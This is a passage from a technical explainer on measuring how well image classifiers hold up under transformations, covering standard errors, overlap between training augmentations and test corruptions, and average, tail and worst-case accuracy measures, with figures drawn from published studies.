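The test images are a sample, so another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Roughly 95% of the time, the score lies within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of similar images would give.

Let $s^2$ be the variance of one right-or-wrong result. At an accuracy of 0.76 it is $0.76\times0.24=0.1824$. Five transformations of 10,000 images give 50,000 results, but these are not 50,000 independent pieces of evidence. A model that misses a small, half-hidden dog in a blurred photograph will probably miss it in the tilted one too. If $r$ is the correlation between the results on two copies of the same image, the mean over that image's $K$ copies has variance

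$$\frac{1}{K^2}\Big[K s^2+K(K-1)\,r s^2\Big]=s^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

The first term in the bracket adds up the variances of the $K$ results, and the second adds up the covariances between them. Averaging over $n$ independent images divides this by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

The factor $1+(K-1)r$ is known in statistics as the "design effect". *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* explains its use in medical trials that assign treatments to whole groups of people. Here each image is a group and its copies are the members.

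With $n=10{,}000$ and $K=5$, the standard error is 0.19 points if correctness is uncorrelated across copies of an image, and 0.43 points if the classifier always gets all five copies right or all five wrong. In the second case, the four extra copies of each image add no precision.

A realistic value lies in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a language-model test with a similar structure, in which 250 mathematics problems each appear in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If copies of images were correlated to the same degree, the standard error in the example would be 0.28 points. Adding more transformations could not reduce it below about 0.23, because the variance levels off at $rs^2/n$, so reducing it further would require more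 images.

In practice, the evaluator can compute the standard error without estimating $r$, by taking the mean of each row in the table of results and dividing the standard deviation of those $n$ row means by $\sqrt{n}$. This also works for unequal weights and, unlike the formula, doesn't assume that every transformation has the same $s^2$. That assumption fails in the example because flips are much easier than solarisation. Longjohn and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws test items at random with replacement and recomputes the score. For a transformation battery, each draw has to take an image together with all its copies.

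If two models are scored on unrelated images and each score has a standard error of 0.28, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.40. If the models saw the same images, the evaluator can subtract one model's row means from the other's, so that the difficulty of images that are hard for both models cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' row means, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.28, and B's lead of one point is more than three times that. B's lead is therefore fairly safe as a claim about these two models and these five transformations.

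A one-point gap in average accuracy between single runs of two training methods is not safe evidence that one method is better, because the gap could easily disappear if the networks were trained again. Training the same network from a different random start gives a different model, and *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* reports how much average accuracy under corruptions varied over five such runs. The standard deviation was mostly below one point on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but reached about two points on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

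### How much the choice of transformations matters

People usually want to know more than how a model copes with five particular edits. If the battery stands for a wider class of shifts, the transformations are a sample too, and a very small one. B's lead over A is −2, +10, −2, −6 and +5 points under the five transformations. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 6.4, so the standard error of the lead is

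$$\frac{6.4}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 2.9\ \text{points}.$$

With only five values, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +9, so B could be well ahead or well behind on the wider class of transformations. Testing a million images would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only five transformations. If the mean and spread stayed the same, establishing a one-point lead would take roughly 160 transformations, all different in kind, since near-copies add little information.

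Brain researchers have made the corresponding mistake for decades. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, discuss experiments in which researchers show people in a scanner a few nouns and verbs, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. The usual analysis treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, so strictly its results hold only for those words. When Westfall and colleagues also treated the stimuli as a sample, they found that the standard test statistics were 50% to 200% too large in most of the datasets they examined.

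The comparison between A and B would be even less certain if the models had faced different batteries. The standard error across transformations is 7.5 points for A's average and 6.1 for B's, which would then combine to 9.7 for the lead. The lead's actual standard error is 2.9 because much of the variation is shared, with solarisation hard for both models and flipping easy for both. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) gives a general rule for benchmarks that difficulty common to all models cancels out of a comparison, but only if the models face the same conditions with the same weights. The remaining variation comes from particular models doing well under particular conditions, such as B's advantage under blur.

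Hardy and colleagues studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and measured the reliability of model rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. They projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, whereas even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10.

The same reasoning favours using many transformations to test image classifiers. With a budget of 50,000 predictions per model, applying five transformations to 10,000 images each leaves the lead with a standard error of 2.9 points. Applying fifty transformations to 1,000 images each would reduce it to about 1.2 points, under the same assumptions about correlation as before and provided the new transformations were as varied as the first five. That condition is hard to meet with standard image libraries.

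*fNIRSAtlas* (2026) directly measured how using only a few tests affects a ranking. It compared ten models on 22 tasks that involve classifying brain activity recorded with near-infrared light. Rankings based on five randomly chosen tasks had a median correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. In a typical selection of five, only 2 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 15 when all 22 tasks were used. A five-test average may therefore rank models in roughly the right order without showing a significant difference between most pairs.

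No real battery of transformations is a random sample of the shifts of interest, so the 2.9 points are best read as a rough indication of how little five transformations can establish.

### Taking clean accuracy into account

A model can have a high average transformed accuracy because it loses little accuracy under the transformations or simply because its clean accuracy is high. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but they would call the first more robust. Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with the trend among many other models, but three simpler adjustments require only the model itself.

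With $a$ for clean accuracy and $t$ for average transformed accuracy, the drop is $a-t$ and the retained share is $t/a$. The third adjustment is accuracy on the transformed copies of only those images that the model classified correctly at first. Call this $R$, and let $q$ be the share of all images that the model got wrong at first but right after the transformation, averaged over the battery. Then

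$$t=aR+q,\qquad a-t=a(1-R)-q,\qquad \frac{t}{a}=R+\frac{q}{a}.$$

For the two invented models this gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 76% | 77% |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 16 points | 13 points |
| Retained share | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on images first classified correctly | 73.9% to 82.6% | 74.4% to 85.6% |

The last row contains ranges because the published accuracies don't determine $q$. If transformations rescue 1% of images for A and 5% for B, then A scores 81.5% and B scores 80.0%, so A does better on this measure but worse on the other three. Determining $q$ requires the full table of results, including those for the clean images.

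Drop and retained share can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 72% loses 18 points and keeps 80% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 60% to 45% loses 15 points and keeps 75%. Both figures should be reported with the raw accuracies, because a useless model that answers "dog" to every picture has a drop of zero and a retained share of 100%.

Researchers who test object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, have settled on the reasonable compromise of reporting both the raw average under corruption and the share of clean performance retained. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) ranks models by their raw average over 15 corruptions at five severities, but also requires every submission to report clean performance and the retained share, so readers can see whether a model gained by being better in general or by coping better with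 corruption. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) uses the same measures and warns that a model with a higher raw average may still deteriorate faster.

### The 2019 dispute over accuracy and robustness

The choice among these measures contributed to a disagreement about whether more accurate networks are also more robust. On their main measure, the mean corruption error, Hendrycks and Dietterich found clear progress from AlexNet, an early and fairly inaccurate network, to ResNet-50. They also computed a relative version, which divides the increase in a network's error under each corruption by AlexNet's increase. This version showed no progress. They wrote in a figure caption that the values "suggest robustness in itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet", and in the abstract they called the changes negligible.

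In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found instead that more accurate models were more robust to neighbouring video frames, to small shifts of the image and to changes of saturation, hue and brightness. They trained each of 12 network designs twice, once from scratch and once starting from an ImageNet model, to recognise objects in frames from YouTube videos. They tested the resulting 24 models on ten synthetic distortions at five severities, and on the real frames just before and after each test frame. They measured robustness as $R$, accuracy on the changed image given that the model had classified the original correctly.

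Gu and colleagues had good reason to avoid the drop, because neighbouring video frames are equally hard to classify and average accuracy is about the same on both. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 frames correctly. When it is given the next frame after each of these 100, it gets eight of the 80 wrong and eight of the other 20 right. The drop is zero despite the eight failures, while $R$ is 90%.

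They give the difference in measures as a reason for the conflicting conclusions, and the formula for the drop shows how this can happen. AlexNet's clean accuracy was 56.5% and ResNet-50's was 76.1%. If both networks kept 80% of their correct answers under some corruption and no wrong answers became right, AlexNet would drop by 11.3 points and ResNet-50 by 15.2. ResNet-50's drop would be a third larger, making it look less robust, only because it had more correct answers to lose. If ResNet-50 kept 85%, it would drop by 11.4 points, almost the same as AlexNet, despite a real improvement in $R$.

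The measure is probably only part of the explanation. Gu and colleagues used milder distortions, different images and no network as weak as AlexNet. They also found no correlation between accuracy and robustness for several of the noisier distortions, which resemble much of ImageNet-C. They conclude that the relation depends heavily on the type of distortion. Separating the effect of the measure from that of the other differences would require computing both measures from the same predictions.

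One weakness of $R$ is that it scores each model on a different set of images. A weak model's correct answers are mostly on easy images, which tend to stay easy after a transformation. This bias should favour weak models, so it can't readily explain why Gu and colleagues found accurate models to be more robust. To remove the bias when comparing two models, an evaluator can compute $R$ only on the images that both classified correctly before the transformation.

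## Overlap between the test transformations and the training data

Blurring the test images creates a distribution shift only if the model was trained on sharp ones. If its training data included blurred copies, accuracy under blur, like clean accuracy, measures how well the model classifies new images of a kind in its training data. A high average accuracy over transformations can therefore mean that the model is robust to distribution shift in general, or only that its developers trained it on the same transformations.

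Transformation batteries are especially likely to overlap with the training data because developers and evaluators use the same libraries. Torchvision offers colour jitter, solarisation and posterisation mainly because people train with them. A developer who copies a standard training script may train on half of the transformations in a typical battery without having seen the battery.

Such training can make a network robust to only a very narrow range of distortions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures from 16 classes. The networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a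 random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. If the battery had included only salt-and-pepper noise, this network would have seemed robust to noise in general.

### Similar effects under different names

A test transformation may not be new to a classifier even if the training code never calls the same function. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with a toy experiment on CIFAR-10 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks, each with one type of transformation, and blended altered copies of each training image into one image. Then they tested the networks on images with motion blur, which was not used in training.

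Networks trained with shifts, shears or rotations made clearly fewer errors than a network trained on clean images, while those trained with posterisation, equalisation or solarisation did no better. This is probably because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, when overlaid, look like motion blur. Researchers commonly remove the exact test corruptions from their training augmentations, but doing so would not have removed this overlap.

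To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues gave each transformation $t$ a position in a feature space:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of numbers in a network's last hidden layer for image $x$. The network must not have been trained on the augmentations under study. The formula gives the average change in those numbers when $t$ alters an image, so two transformations with similar effects get similar values even if they are implemented differently.

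A training recipe usually produces many different transformations, and their average position is a poor guide to what the network has learned. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. As they reduced the share of noise, the mixture's average position moved steadily away from impulse noise, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero.

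Their measure, the Minimal Sample Distance, therefore uses only the closest training transformation:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of transformations from the training recipe and $c$ is a random instance of the test corruption. Suppose the feature space had two dimensions, with the corruption at (3, 0) and three training transformations at (3, 1), (−5, 0) and (−4, 2). The Minimal Sample Distance would be 1, because the first transformation is that close, although the recipe's average position, (−2, 1), is about 5.1 away.

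Mintun and colleagues tested the measure with every subset of nine common transformations, which gives 512 training recipes. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled something in their training. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise. Recipes with solarisation did better on that corruption, probably because both effects add bright pixels. The correlation was low for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so a large distance doesn't prove that a test is new.

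Evaluators also can't dismiss an overlap just because the developers rarely used the transformation. AugMix, a popular method that blends several altered copies of each image, would normally produce about five million different transformations in one of these training runs, but Mintun and colleagues found that about 1,000 random ones worked equally well.

### Testing with unfamiliar corruptions

Several augmentation methods had greatly reduced errors on ImageNet-C. To find out how much of the improvement would remain on corruptions that looked different, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new ones and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. These include checkerboards, wave patterns, sparkles and distortions like those of light passing through water.

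Two precautions make this a good test. The researchers set the transformation strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C, which separates the effect of unfamiliar transformations from the effect of harder ones. They also fixed the selection procedure before looking at the results of any augmentation method.

The table shows error rates in percent. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, is the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remained on the new set.

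| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repaints images in artistic styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (adds noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT (learns the most harmful noise) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
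| DeepAugment (distorts images with an altered network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method lost some of its advantage, which changed the ranking. AugMix and Patch Gaussian tied on ImageNet-C but were 4.2 points apart on the new set. Patch Gaussian adds noise to training images, and three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise, so its good result there was weak evidence of robustness to other corruptions.

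Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation. The change in their error ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1, so the new set was not simply harder. But overlap is probably not the whole explanation, because Stylized-ImageNet lost two-thirds of its improvement even though its training images look like none of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

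The new set is also so small that individual corruptions can greatly affect the result. Without the checkerboard and one type of speckled noise, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Almost all of the improvement it appeared to keep came from those two corruptions. The speckled noise resembles impulse noise, so it may not have been very new.

### Matching spatial frequencies

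A second way to compare training and test images is by spatial frequency. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad waves for gradual changes of light and narrow ones for fine detail. The Fourier transform of the difference between a corrupted image and the original shows which frequencies the corruption affects. Brightness and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, defocus blur and pixelation affect middle ones, and random noise is strongest at high ones.

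*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson et al., 2022) used this description to compare CIFAR-10 networks trained on clean images, with AugMix, or with Gaussian noise. Accuracy was higher when the frequencies in the training data more closely matched those in the shifted test data. Networks trained with AugMix did better on contrast changes and defocus blur, while those trained with Gaussian noise did better on Gaussian and impulse noise. Two augmentations are fairly weak evidence for a general law, but the result agrees with those of Mintun and colleagues. It also suggests a check that takes little compute, since computing the frequencies requires no trained network.

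### When the training data come from the web

All these checks assume that the evaluator knows what the model trained on. Knowing this is much harder for models trained on billions of pictures from the web, where many photographs are already blurred, grainy, badly lit or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are therefore no longer a distribution shift for such models. They easily found similar-looking pictures in LAION, a huge public collection of web images, by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms.

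They replaced the old corruptions with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures fall into 16 broad classes, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and each person saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five strengths, for the model with the best overall score (a large vision transformer called EVA) and for the best human observer.

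| Distortion | What it does | EVA | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a picture of similar colour | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | displaces regions and colour channels | 70.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with overlapping figures | 81.0 | 40.4 |
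| Stickers | covers the image with patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 67.5 | 55.2 |

The average person scored 47.0% and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%). Both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The more lasting result is that models could score very differently on the new distortions even though their ImageNet-C scores had levelled off.

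Li and colleagues offer two numerical arguments that the distortions in LAION-C differ more from the training data of web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C do. The first is that LAION-C has a larger Fréchet inception distance from LAION, about 70 compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. This distance compares the average and spread of a network's features in two collections of images. The second is that models perform much worse on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that a test on which models perform poorly probably differs more from their training data than one they solve almost perfectly.

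### Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty

An image can be hard to classify because it is unfamiliar or because the object is no longer visible. A solid black square is as hard as an image can be, yet such images are common on the web. At the highest strength, LAION-C's shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues also chose the strengths so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess at the highest level. Because they built in much of the difficulty, it isn't independent evidence that the distortions are novel.

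The same reasoning gives an awkward result for the luminance checkerboard, on which EVA scored 97.2%. Either the distortion is less unusual than it looks, or the model handles a new distortion well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can't distinguish these explanations. The Fréchet distance has a similar weakness, because severe distortion changes an image's features whether or not the training data contained that type.

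In another experiment, which provides better evidence, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on LAION and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, recovering about 30 of the 43 points it had lost to the distortions, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 99%. They ran the experiment to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, but it also suggests that much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. They warn that the retrained model probably relies on cues that people wouldn't use.

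The same experiment on ImageNet-C is missing. If practice helped much less there, at similar starting accuracy, the case for LAION-C's novelty would be strong. Matching the difficulty of the two tests for a reference model, as Mintun and colleagues did, would also help. Even without these experiments, web-trained models have almost certainly seen blur and compression. LAION-C's distortions are probably less common, but photo mosaics and glitch art are popular enough online that it would be too strong to say the models have never seen them.

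### Keeping the test separate from training

The simplest remedy is to use different transformations for training and testing. An evaluator lists every transformation used in training, with its parameter ranges, and removes these from the test battery. When comparing models, the evaluator should remove every transformation that any of them trained on.

Such overlap could affect the comparison between models A and B, the hypothetical models from the previous section. B led by 77% to 76% over five transformations. Suppose both had trained with flips and colour jitter, and B had also trained with blur. Only perspective and solarisation would then be new to both, and A would lead on those by 65% to 64.5%. B's lead in the full average would come from its training with blur.

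Different functions can have similar effects, so it is safer to hold out whole families of transformations. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, offer a way to find families that are really separate. They train three otherwise identical networks, one with corruption 1, one with corruption 2 and one with neither. Let $R_c^m$ be the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ retains under corruption $c$, and let $s$ be the network trained with neither. The overlap is

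$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{s}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the network trained on neither retains 50% of its accuracy under blur and 40% under noise. Training on blur raises these figures to 90% under blur and 60% under noise, and training on noise raises them to 70% under blur and 90% under noise. The overlap is then $\frac12(0.20/0.50+0.20/0.40)=0.45$. A score of 0 means that training on neither corruption helps with the other, and identical corruptions score 1.

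On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laugros and colleagues found substantial overlap among the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression of ImageNet-C. They also tried two corruptions of their own, a border of uniform brightness around the image and a uniform square covering part of it, and neither overlapped with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. Three of four networks known for their robustness on ImageNet-C did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both new corruptions. Computing all the overlap scores for ImageNet-C meant training thirty models and took two weeks on one graphics processor, but other evaluators can use published scores to choose their test transformations.

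Published "held-out" tests don't always meet this standard. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) transferred robustness from a network trained on the 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C to a second network, which they tested on four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a saturation change. Mintun and colleagues consider these extra corruptions too similar to the main ones to serve as a separate test. Good accuracy on speckle noise and Gaussian blur shows that robustness to noise and blur carried over, but it is weak evidence of robustness to new kinds of change.

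### Training with and without the overlap

Removing overlapping transformations from the battery makes the test smaller. If the evaluator can retrain the model, it is better to keep the battery, remove the overlap from the training recipe and report results for both recipes. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) did this for software that checks product photographs for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly assigned each test image to one of seven conditions: unaltered, darkened by 20%, 40% or 60%, or with its contents shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15%.

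The full training recipe included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges as the test. The second recipe left out both groups of augmentations. The table shows AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance, for both recipes and for two of the strongest existing detectors.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Mixed conditions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Recipe without overlap | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.7 |
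| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 29.6 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 34.1 |

The augmentations that overlap with the test transformations raised the scores on unaltered and altered images by almost the same amount, so they explain none of the difference in drops. Without the second row, a reader could reasonably suspect that the full recipe held up only because its training included transformations like those in the test. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness on the second recipe alone.

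The separation still isn't complete. They kept blur and noise in both recipes and acknowledge that these may have helped. Both versions also started from DINOv3, a network pretrained on an enormous collection of web images that almost certainly included dark photographs and small objects. Retraining the final stage can't remove what the network learned from those images, and few evaluators have the resources to repeat the pretraining with a filtered collection.

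For web-trained models, the practical alternative is to invent distortions that are unlikely to be in the training data, as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C. These tests become less useful over time, because developers may train on the published distortions deliberately or collect examples from the web by accident. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. Evaluators can also write new transformations for each round of testing and keep them private until the models are final.

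### When overlap does no harm

There is a good argument that much of this caution is unnecessary. If a factory expects its lamps to dim, its engineers should train and test the detector on darkened images. They want to know whether it will work under dim lamps, and it doesn't matter to them whether it does so by generalising or because it saw similar images in training. Removing the overlap from the training data would mean testing a model they don't intend to use. In Efe and Temizel's experiment, the full recipe was better on both unaltered and altered images, so the model trained with it would be the sensible one to install.

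Mintun and colleagues also found that networks generalised among similar transformations, so a few simple augmentations can protect against many more complicated changes. Because rare examples of a transformation in the training data were enough, a developer can include a wide variety without giving up much accuracy on any one of them. In their tests, broader augmentation methods generally kept more of their advantage on the new corruptions than Patch Gaussian did. A model trained on many different changes may really be more robust, and a rule that discounted all of that training would understate its robustness.

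The argument works when the evaluator knows what changes to expect and has checked that the training augmentations imitate them well. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that imitating an expected shift is powerful but leaves open how to prepare for unexpected ones. Average transformed accuracy is usually a proxy for robustness to unexpected shifts, and accuracy on transformations used in training is poor evidence of that robustness. An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting separate averages for the transformations used in training and for new ones.

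## What an average conceals

Even if every transformation in a battery is new to the model, the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed across images, transformations and strengths, so two models that both score 80% can have very different patterns of error.

### The same average, different failures

Suppose each test applies a random transformation, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model then classifies image $i$ correctly. Average transformed accuracy is the mean of the $p_i$. If the evaluator draws $k$ transformations independently, the model gets image $i$ right every time with probability $p_i^k$. The expected share of images that survive all $k$ draws is therefore

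$$V_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k}.$$

An "even" model that has probability $p=0.8$ of classifying each image correctly under a random transformation has an average accuracy of 0.8. So does a "split" model with $p=1$ for 80% of the images and $p=0$ for the rest. Over ten independent draws, the even model's survival rate, meaning the expected share of images it classifies correctly every time, is $0.8^{10}\approx0.11$, while the split model's is 0.80. These are the lowest and highest rates possible for that average, because a model with average $m$ must have a survival rate between $m^k$ and $m$ over $k$ draws.

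Which model is better depends on the use. If someone tries ten edits of a banned picture to get it past a content filter, at least one edit gets through the even model 89% of the time and the split model 20% of the time. For an app that identifies plants, the even model is better. If a user takes eleven photos of each plant and goes with the majority answer, the even model would be right for about 99% of plants, assuming that the errors are independent, while extra photos of the same plant don't help with the split model.

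### Random and worst-case rotations

Real networks fall between these extremes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. They measured accuracy under one random combination, the worst of ten random combinations, and the worst of 775 combinations on a regular grid (31 angles and 25 shifts). The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary networks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The last column, calculated from the random accuracy, is the percentage of images that would be classified correctly in all ten draws if every image were equally fragile.

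| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst on the grid | Ten draws, if equally fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 26.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 | 1.0 |

On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst of ten random transformations is much closer to the average accuracy under random transformations than to what it would be if all images were equally fragile, so the errors fall largely on the same images. The 24% of images that the network misclassifies untransformed explain only part of this. If those stayed wrong and the others were equally fragile, only about 12% of all images would be classified correctly under all ten transformations. Engstrom and colleagues found directly that few combinations in the grid caused errors for most images, while at least a fifth of the grid caused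 errors for a significant fraction.

Random accuracy also understated the difference between training methods. One CIFAR-10 network was trained on random rotations and shifts from the test range, and another on the worst of ten such changes to each image. Their random accuracies were 90.9% and 92.4%, but on the grid they scored 58.9% and 69.2%.

Cropping doesn't explain the low worst-case figures. When the researchers placed the ImageNet pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, grid accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%. The harmful angles also didn't form one continuous range. A classifier could get an image wrong at 12 degrees and right at 20, so testing only the largest angles would miss errors. Even a grid can miss errors between its points, so 31.4% is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

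Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested newer networks with shifts that, unlike a 30-degree tilt, nobody would notice. They resized each of 1,000 ImageNet images to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 square, and moved the crop by as little as one pixel, keeping the object fully in view. This imitates a tiny turn of the camera, since one column of pixels leaves on one side and a new one enters on the other.

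A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's predicted class 2.4% of the time, but about 6.5% of the images had at least one such shift that changed it. At nine pixels, the figures were 4.1% and 15.8% for DINOv2, and 8.4% and 30.2% for ResNet-50. These figures measure prediction consistency, not accuracy.

The paper's abstract gives a much more alarming figure of about 40% for one-pixel shifts. It comes from a stricter test of whether the network's internal description of the shifted image still has the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 pictures of the same class. The figure matters for image search, but it is not a classification error rate.

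### Between the average and the worst case

Worst-case accuracy has the opposite fault to the average, because it treats an image with one failure the same as an image with a thousand. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of two images, one that a model classifies correctly under 99% of small changes and another that it classifies correctly under only 1%. A worst-case test counts both as failures.

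A tail measure allows a small failure rate. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an image as a failure only if the model gets it wrong with probability above $\rho$. The corresponding accuracy is

$$T_\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i\ge 1-\rho\big].$$

At $\rho=0$ this is essentially worst-case accuracy. The argument for a small positive tolerance is that a few rare changes often account for most of the difference between average and worst-case results. The table adds a third invented model, with $p=0.98$ for 80% of the images and $p=0.08$ for the rest.

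| Model | Average | Right on all of ten draws | Failure rate at most 5% | Right under every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Split | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rare failures | 80% | 65% | 80% | 0% |

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, estimated such a tail measure for rotations, blurs and colour changes. They trained three copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: one on ordinary images, one on adversarial images made to mislead it, and one on images from an attack that limits how different they look to people. These are the results in percent for rotations of up to 35 degrees:

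| Training | One random rotation | Failure rate below 5% | Worst on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.8 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| Adversarial | 74.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Perceptual adversarial | 55.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

The first two networks differ by only 2.3 points on average, but the ordinary one has twice as many images with a low failure rate. The last two differ by 18.6 points on average but are nearly equal in the worst case. The middle column is approximate because it comes from a cautious statistical test of whether the predicted class stays the same.

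Tail measures require many random draws per image. Even if a model makes no errors on an image, it takes 59 draws to conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, and about 300 to conclude that it is below 1%. On ImageNet, the test in *PRoA* used several thousand draws per image on average. Taking the worst result from ten draws requires only those ten, so it is more practical for a large test set.

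Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead raise the loss under each change to a power $q$, average the results and take the $q$-th root. At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the worst case. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ is hard to interpret. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, an image misclassified under 1% of changes has a loss of 0.01 at $q=1$, 0.1 at $q=2$ and 0.63 at $q=10$. A 1% tolerance for errors is much easier to explain to someone deciding whether to use the model.

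Which images a measure includes also matters. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average, tail and worst-case results for 229 models under small random or adversarial changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 97.6% under random noise, had a failure rate of at most 1% on 89.8% of images, and had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the corresponding figures were 99.6%, 98.0% and 49.5%.

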